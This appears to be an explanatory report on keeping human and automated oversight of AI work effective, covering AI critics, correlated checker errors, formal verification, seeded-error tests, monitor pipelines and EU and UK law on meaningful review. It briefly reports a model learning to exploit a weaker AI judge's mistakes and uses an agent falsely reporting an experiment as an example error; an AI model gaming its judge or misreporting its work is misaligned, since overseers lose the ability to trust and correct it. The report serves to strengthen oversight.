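In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection on the false premise that the program had a special rule for zero. Running the program once with that input would have shown that the critic was right.

One good critique may therefore be nearly as useful as a full debate for checking a finished answer, and cost less to run. Before relying on critiques, a team can compare the critic with the judge on a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and part of the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

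Both sets of experiments by Elasky and Nakasako used AI judges and short tasks with answers that a computer could check, so they reveal little about human judges, research plans or an agent's work over several days. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

These results also don't show what debate does during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a weaker AI judge's verdicts soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When researchers added a critic and trained the models through debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this. Later rounds may therefore be more useful in training than in checking finished answers.

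### When two checkers make the same mistake

A critic can help only if it catches the first model's errors. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both, but far more do if the checks tend to miss the same ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of errors that the two checks miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

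**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

When both checks miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (always the same errors) | 10% |

If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors escape as a team would expect if it assumed the misses were unrelated. The second check catches nothing that the first one missed if the correlation is 1.

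Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation by having pairs of AI models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge whether fixed claims were true. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. The test showed only a small benefit from the common recommendation to have one company's model check another's. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. A different method of reading the verdicts reversed the order.

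The formula helps explain why, since a more accurate second checker can reduce joint misses more than a less correlated one. In the example above, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second checker that misses only 5% of errors would cut them to about 2.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false. Half of the claims in these tests were false to begin with, so the share would be much lower for work that is mostly right. They also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about opposite claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim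 and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and this method misses the error.

Larger surveys also found that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade others overrated models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

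In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the similarity, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer. Human reviewers share blind spots too, and the testers in Anthropic's permission study tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated check. Still, these results are a good reason to measure how often two checks fail together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

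### Verified on paper

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI checking AI can create false confidence across an economy. In their model, checking a task costs either a person's time or an AI's computing, whichever is cheaper. As computing power grows, AI checks become affordable for more tasks, so the share of work that counts as verified can hold steady even while human expertise declines. But if the AI that checks has the same weaknesses as the AI that did the work, actual reliability can fall.

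At a hypothetical company, staff check 1,000 AI outputs a month. Of these, 5% are wrong, and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 10 escape. The company then raises output to 10,000 a month and gives all the checking to a second AI, which catches 90% of errors on a standard test. The company still reports that it verifies everything, and it expects to miss 50 of the 500 errors. But the test contains few of the mistakes that both models overlook. If the checker catches only half of the errors in the company's own work, 250 escape.

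| | Before | After, as reported | After, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Escaped errors as a share of outputs | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Catalini and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that shared weaknesses do a great deal of damage. Given the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found, a second AI check would be much less valuable than it appears, but still worth having. An AI check can also be better than the human check it replaces, as it was for permission prompts in Claude Code. The warning about shared weaknesses applies most clearly where nobody measures how automated checks affect quality, as at the British audit firms.

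### Machine-checked proof

Human effort can fall most safely when a computer can prove that the work is correct, which is called formal verification. A person states exactly what must be true of a program, for example that it never reads memory it shouldn't. An AI then writes a proof in a special language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

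It doesn't matter how many mistakes the AI makes while writing a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker isn't a language model, so there is no reason to expect it to share the AI's blind spots. Its rules are simple enough that experts can examine them closely once and then reuse them for every proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much computer-checked proofs can reduce the reading people must do. The theorem, which concerns sums of whole-number powers, fits on one line, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify. In 11 days, Claude wrote a version of the proof that a computer could check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians can trust the result without reading those lines, as long as they confirm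 that the formal statement and the definitions it relies on correctly express Fermat's claim.

Software has been hard to verify because proofs took so much expert labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, some of which had to be fixed before the proofs could succeed.

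The comparison with seL4 is loose. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what a detailed description requires, while the new proofs establish something narrower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their limits. The proofs show that 239 test programs that call the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. They don't cover other uses of the libraries, or hardware faults that the model leaves out.

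A proof also can't show that someone chose the wrong property to prove. The billing program that ignored refunds could be proved never to crash. Or suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always produces a list in the right order. A program that discards every item and returns an empty list meets that requirement. The programmer also has to require that the new list contain the same items as the old one.

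Human work therefore moves from reading code to deciding what the code must do and checking that the formal statement captures it. This can save a lot of effort when the statement is short and many programs need the same property, as with memory safety. It saves less when the rules are long and full of exceptions, as in a tax program, because the statement may be almost as hard to get right as the code. Nobody knows how to write a complete statement of what makes an agent's advice good. An AI can draft a statement or look for gaps in one, but the person who approves it then faces the same difficulties as with any other AI critique.

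## Which measurements would tell efficient from eroded oversight?

The figures that companies collect most easily look much the same whether oversight is efficient or eroded:

- Hours spent on review fall when the AI needs less checking and also when reviewers stop looking.
- The approval rate rises when the AI makes fewer errors and also when reviewers miss more of them.
- Throughput rises when reviewers find errors faster and also when they approve items without reading them.
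- Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide because people can feel just as sure about work whose faults they missed, as Dissanayake and colleagues found.
- A lack of reported incidents may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed.

Reviewers' speed and confidence can improve while their accuracy stays the same. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a test of a review screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

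### Signs of saturation

AI agents can act faster and in greater numbers than their human overseers can follow. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation and warn that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload at each level of risk. If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

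They also propose tracking six signs: how long items wait for approval, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate, how often they override the AI, and their catch rate on seeded errors. Most of these are ambiguous on their own. Overrides become rarer when the AI improves and also when reviewers give up. A queue can be short because reviewers are keeping up or because they approve everything. Only the catch rate on seeded errors directly measures whether reviewers find errors. But the other five are easy to collect, and a sudden change in one of them is a good reason to run a better test.

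Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar signs, including whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, which is ambiguous in the same way. They also suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work. This is more useful, because careful reviewers should usually spend longer on a complicated change than on a simple one, even if the agent is very good. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any figure managers use as a target becomes a less reliable measure.

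### Seven more useful measures

Oversight can be efficient and eroded at the same time, so a team needs to measure both how much harm is getting past oversight now and whether people could still find and correct errors if there were more of them. Second reviews and errors that surface later mainly measure the harm, while the other five measures in the table mainly concern people's ability to find and correct errors.

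| Measure | If oversight is efficient | If oversight is eroded | How to carry it out | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Steady or rising | Falling | Plant known errors in ordinary work and remove them before they take effect | Seeded errors may be too easy; reviewers may recognise them or warn each other |
| Blind second review | Errors in approved work do no more harm than before | Approved work contains more errors, or a larger share of all errors | Have a careful reviewer check a random sample without knowing the first verdict | Both reviewers may miss the same errors; managers may leave out difficult items |
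| Errors that surface later | Their total harm does not rise | Their total harm rises, perhaps after a long delay | Count errors found by customers or other outsiders, and trace each to the review that passed it | Some errors never surface; teams may discourage reports |
| Unaided skill tests | Scores hold for the skills reviewers still need | Scores fall | Switch the AI off and set fresh cases with known answers | People may try harder than usual or practise for the test |
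| Effort after a change | Rises after a new model, new task or incident, then eases as good evidence builds up | Stays flat | Compare the time and checks spent on each item before and after | People may spend longer without finding more |
| What people catch that the automated check misses | A useful share, wherever people still review | Almost nothing | Give reviewers errors that the automated check has already missed | The check's unknown misses may be different |
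| Stopping or reversing an action in time | People undo it before serious harm, even during a surge | Repair comes too late or fails | Stage a harmful action in a safe copy of the system and time the response | Staff may expect the drill; teams may test only actions that are easy to undo |

### What airports learned from fake threats

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and immediately find out whether it was a fake. If it was, they check the bag again without the added picture.

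*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags. The paper compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security.

Screeners who spotted more of the fake threats also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their score on the fakes. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the fakes. Scores on the fakes were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would find.

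Unconvincing fake images may be one reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of projected images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation.

The test also became less informative. Over the four years, the average score rose to around 90%, either because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. Most scores were now close together, so the airport needed more fakes to tell good screeners from poor ones. To reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, it needed 93 fakes per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy pictures when the average score approaches 90%.

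Reviewers of AI work would see far fewer seeded errors than screeners see fake threats. The average screener saw about 345 fake threats in six months. In the same period, a programmer who reviews 40 changes a month, 3% of them with a seeded error, would see about seven. That is too few to judge one person, but 50 such programmers would see about 360 in total, enough to track the group's performance. Reporting only the group's results would also reduce the worry about surveillance.

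In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI developers use seeded errors. They note that US regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples without being told their known results. Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

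### Seeded errors are often too easy

AI reviewers, too, catch planted errors more often than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on reviewing code for computer chips. Each of 42 designs had two versions, one with a real bug written by another AI model and one with an artificial bug made by changing a single operation. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that artificial bugs may be easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, whereas a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right.

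The gap was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automated checks on an AI's answers to questions about databases. The checks stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the AI's own wrong answers. The researchers had planted the kinds of error the checks were designed to find, and real mistakes can be of other kinds.

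*DataTrace* (2026) found a similar mismatch between real incidents and planted faults in data systems. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors that raised no alarm, while many of the planted faults caused visible failures.

These three studies tested software, so the gap could be larger or smaller for human reviewers, although the airport results show a gap in the same direction. A falling catch rate on equally hard seeded errors is good evidence that reviewers are getting worse, but the rate itself is probably higher than their catch rate on real errors.

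Seeded errors also have to stay equally hard to detect for a comparison over time to mean much. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected more errors as they became more blatant. A team could therefore raise its catch rate just by planting more blatant errors. Publishing a separate catch rate for each level of difficulty would expose this.

Tests should also report the false alarm rate alongside the catch rate. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of buggy designs but rejected 58.8% of correct ones. Tests should require reviewers to say what is wrong, too. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

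The seeded errors also need to be checked. Mahmud found that six supposedly buggy designs actually worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss, so without the check he would have wrongly blamed the reviewers for passing working designs.

### How many seeded errors are enough

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for clean items also applies to seeded errors. If reviewers catch all 300 in a test, their miss rate on errors of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

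This applies only to errors like those in the test. If just five of the 300 seeded errors involved deleted customer data, catching all five would still be consistent with missing up to 45% of such errors. Rare, serious errors therefore need to make up a larger share of seeded errors than of real ones.

A large decline in the catch rate takes fewer seeded errors to detect than a small one. A team needs about 80 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, with a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 in each period. With only 20 in each period, a fall from 16 caught to 12 could easily be chance.

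Small teams can combine results over a longer period, but they will then notice a decline later. They can also run a one-day test with many more errors than usual. That would show whether reviewers can recognise the errors, but not how well they notice them when errors are rare.

### A second look at approved work

In a blind second review, a more careful reviewer checks a random sample of approved items without knowing the first verdict. This method uses real errors, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic seeded ones. Mixing in some rejected items keeps the second reviewer from guessing that everything passed, and shows how often the first reviewers rejected good work.

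Suppose reviewers check 10,000 items, correctly reject 200 and approve the rest. A second reviewer then checks 500 of the approved items and finds five errors. That suggests about 1% of approved items are wrong, or roughly 100 in all. The first reviewers would then have caught about 200 of 300 errors, or 67%.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The number that escaped could plausibly be from about 30 to 230, so the catch rate could be from 47% to 87%. The second reviewer may also miss some errors, which would make the best estimate of the catch rate too high.

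When two people independently review the same items, the overlap between their findings can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. If they find *n₁* and *n₂* errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁n₂ / m**

Suppose two reviewers find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer also found half of the other errors, then 30 is half of the total, and there are 60 errors. Together they found 50 different errors, so an estimated 10 remain unseen. Chance alone could move the estimate of 60 by about 10 in either direction.

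The estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots. If the work also contains 40 errors that neither would notice, the formula still gives 60 when the true total is 100. The reviewers then appear to catch 67% and 50% of errors, but really catch 40% and 30%.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives an example of such blind spots. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Adding another similar reviewer would probably not reveal omissions like these.

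Errors that surface later can expose shared blind spots if the people who find them had no part in the review. Interval cancers did this in the Swedish screening trial. For software, the equivalents include bugs that customers report and security holes that outsiders find.

A team should count errors that reviewers missed by the month in which the work was approved, because an error that a customer reports today may have escaped review a year ago. The team should also follow each month's work for the same length of time, or recent reviews will look better only because fewer of their errors have been found. More users can produce more reports even if review hasn't changed, so the team should weigh the harm as well as count complaints.

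### Whether people still have the skill and use it

In an unaided skill test, reviewers work on cases with the AI switched off, and the team compares their scores with earlier ones, ideally from before they started using AI. If those scores don't exist, the team can compare the reviewers with similar people who don't use AI, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

If reviewers miss errors in ordinary work but find similar ones in a drill with a reward, they probably have the skill but are making less effort in ordinary work. Announced drills are better for measuring that skill, and unannounced drills are better for measuring how people normally review.

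The test should cover the skills that reviewing still requires. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did in completed work, why they did it, what evidence they used, and where someone could have intervened. They would measure how accurate the answers are, how long reviewers take, and how confident they feel. They also recommend reserving a share of decisions for people so that they maintain their skills.

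Reviewers who have reduced checking for good reasons should check more when they encounter a new model or a new kind of task. If review time and the number of tests stay flat, reviewers are probably acting out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of response in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial drafts for planted wrong figures. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine.

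More effort helped in that task because looking up the right figure exposed the error. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, many people checked the code and still missed the defect because they ran the wrong tests. A rise in effort is therefore a good sign, but a team also needs to know whether the extra checks find anything.

### What people add to an automated check

A person who catches 80% of errors adds nothing if the automated check already caught the same ones. A team can measure what people add by giving them errors that the check missed. In Anthropic's tester study, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated check.

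A low figure can mean that reviewers have stopped looking or that the remaining errors are too hard for them to find. If attentive experts with plenty of time also miss the errors, telling ordinary reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to help. Dropping that human check may then be efficient, provided that the team improves the automated check or limits the harm from errors it misses.

People who see only what an automated check flags can't catch what it misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

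Pistillo and colleagues want to measure the whole oversight process by planting errors anywhere in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted errors, an automated filter passes 30 of those to people, and people recognise 24. The monitor catches 90% and people catch 80% of what they see, but the whole process catches only 24% if nothing else stops the other 76 errors.

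### Stopping or reversing an action in time

Finding an error helps only if someone can still act on it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was not stopped for another 2.5 hours, so faster monitoring would have saved little time.

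A full drill should therefore measure the time from the harmful action, not from the order to halt, until people have repaired the damage.

The drill should also include a surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, and a drill would show how many it could find and how quickly. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report separately any flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise, a company could improve its response time by letting agents close difficult cases.

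*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a simple measure of reversibility: the share of reversible actions that can be undone within a stated time. A high share is reassuring about actions such as deleting a backed-up file, but the measure leaves out actions that can't be undone at all, such as leaking customer data. The team should therefore also count how many of the agent's possible actions are irreversible.

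Human review also needs to happen while it can still change the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, it may have already built on the disputed action by the time a refusal arrives.

### READY: reliability depends on the reviewers

In September 2026 researchers at Scale AI published a method that includes the reviewers in the estimate of an AI system's reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, consider an agent that handles some cases alone and sends the rest to people. Let *c* be the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole system is:

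**R = ca + (1 − c)h**

READY chooses the cheapest review policy that appears to meet a target on one set of cases, then tests it on a separate set. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for *R* also meets the target. Teams can measure *h* or state it as an assumption. They have to test the system again if the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes materially.

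Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agents that answered questions about 750 patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. People would review the cases where an agent stated low confidence. On the half of the cases used to choose the review policies, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to where it would fail.

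Those results assume that people get 90% of reviewed cases right, because the study included no human review. For Sonnet 5, about 84% of the cases accepted without review were right, so the estimated overall reliability was 85.6%. If reviewers got only half of their cases right, overall reliability would be about 74%, below the target.

READY also gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system still qualifies, about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. If reviewers' success fell from 90% to 75%, the system using GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify, even if the AI's performance stayed the same. A team that measures its reviewers' success can therefore find out how much erosion its system can tolerate.

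Teams have to measure *h* on the cases reviewers would actually receive, which are the ones the AI was unsure about. Those may be harder than average, so a test on ordinary cases could make *h* look too high. A single qualification test also can't show how well reviewers will do after a year of routine approvals. Chatrath and colleagues' method doesn't include ongoing monitoring, so a team would need to add its own repeated measurements of *h*.

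### When the tests stop working

As models improve, old planted errors become too easy to find. AI reviewers did so well on Litvak's first set that it could no longer distinguish between the reviewers, so he had to make harder errors, partly by deleting important information. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether AI can find errors in scientific papers, filters out easy ones. In a set of papers from outside machine learning, only 7% of the errors GPT-5 inserted remained after filtering.

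Real errors may grow subtler at the same time. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the AI's errors are obvious, reviewers catch 84% overall. If a better model makes fewer obvious errors and their share falls to 20%, reviewers catch 51%. Oversight has eroded even though the reviewers are as good as before. A test that seeds errors in the old mix would still show a catch rate of 84%.

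Recent real errors can keep the test up to date. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses, errors that someone caught just in time. People first examine each case with plenty of time to establish the right answer, then the team tests whether reviewers catch the error under their normal workload. This method covers only errors that somebody has already found, so the test may still lack the ones that are hardest to detect.

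In some fields, including parts of AI safety research, nobody can work out the right answer even with plenty of time. That makes it unclear what would count as a seeded error, how to score an unaided test, or whether a second reviewer's verdict is better than the first.

A team can still plant errors in the account of the work. For example, it could change an agent's report to claim the agent ran an experiment when the log shows it didn't. Reviewers who compare the report with the log should notice. This measures whether they check the evidence, but not whether they would recognise a bad conclusion drawn from true evidence. Independent second reviews also keep some value, because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong, though agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

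Tests of stopping and reversing actions hold up best as models improve, because people can check that they have restored a system without knowing whether the agent's original decision was wise. Tracking errors that surface later remains useful where it eventually becomes clear whether a decision was right, but that can take years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Changes in review effort remain measurable, but they show only that people are responding to risk. Tests of unaided skill remain useful only for the parts of a task that people can do and score without the AI.

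If nobody can judge the work and its errors never surface, none of these measurements can show that less review is safe. The team can still limit what the AI can do and practise undoing its actions.

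## Do laws require review that works, or only review that happens?

Some laws require a person to review an AI system's decisions, whatever a company's own measurements show. The main European rules require "effective" oversight or "meaningful" human involvement, so on paper the review has to work. In practice, a company can prove that someone looked at a decision much more easily than it can prove that they reviewed it well. These laws mostly cover serious decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, credit and public services, so most code review falls outside them.

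### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places special duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or keep medical devices safe. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems (providers) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to enable overseers, as appropriate, to:

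- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

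Nearly all of this concerns what overseers are able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

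The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it changed some related rules. The Commission can now limit how the article applies to certain products if other EU law protects people equally well. Employers also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI in general. They only have to take measures that support such knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

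### Who answers for automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that both the provider and the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) can do something about it, but that the Act gives the duty only to the provider. The provider must help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the overseers work for the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions.

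Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 together with Article 14 and hold both providers and deployers responsible.

A provider might try to comply with Article 14 by giving overseers a notice that people tend to trust machines too much. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this inadequate, because the article requires oversight to be effective. A reviewer with 400 cases to clear by evening could know about this automation bias and still approve everything. A provider could also overcorrect by encouraging overseers to distrust the system. Overseers would then reject some good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases are decided wrongly.

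A breach would be hard to prove. Someone who approves a wrong output may have trusted the machine blindly or weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Telling these apart usually requires examining many decisions or running an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive.

Showing that automation bias caused a mistake also requires a known right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still judge the shortlist fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. It is therefore unclear whether approving the shortlist was a mistake, let alone one caused by automation bias.

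They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records for signs such as approvals that came too quickly. That would expose the crudest failures but miss people who take their time and still overlook the error, as many of Recchia and colleagues' participants did. Testing reviewers with seeded errors would provide better evidence because the right answers are known, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

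### Telling a decision from a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person consents. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends partly on what human review is enough to keep a decision from being "solely" automated.

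Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud took this question to court in Amsterdam. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

The appeal court disagreed in 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The court also had no concrete examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers.

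Uber won when the judges accepted its description of the review and lost when they wanted evidence. The obvious evidence, how often reviewers overruled the software, has the same weakness as an approval rate.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). In draft guidance from 2025, the regulator said that reviewers need real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted (described in PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

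In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR if it depends decisively on an automated score, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

These tests establish whether the reviewer really influences the decision, but not how well they review. Someone who reads every file and has full authority but misses four out of five errors might well pass.

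British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The version for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force in February 2026. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, interprets the general version in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this draft, reviewers must understand the system, consider the relevant facts and be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, so spot checks don't count.

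The draft may change. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the final guidance as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says that courts will have to take a later statutory code into account.

The spot-check rule is a problem for the sampling methods that factories use. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions and thoroughly reviews 500 of them, chosen at random. It may know its error rate well, but the other 9,500 decisions count as solely automated. A company that reviews all 10,000 badly might avoid that label. The rule still makes sense for the individual, because a low average error rate doesn't help someone the system wrongly refused housing support.

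The label also matters less in Britain than it did. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) explains that the law has moved from prohibiting most such decisions to allowing them with safeguards. A British company with good reasons to review less can therefore often do so, if people can contest a decision and have a human look at it again. A company in the EU would need to qualify for one of the GDPR's exceptions.

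Several American states, including Maryland and Texas, are adding requirements for human review when government agencies use AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

### When a required reviewer makes things worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the errors remain. The promise of a human reviewer also makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

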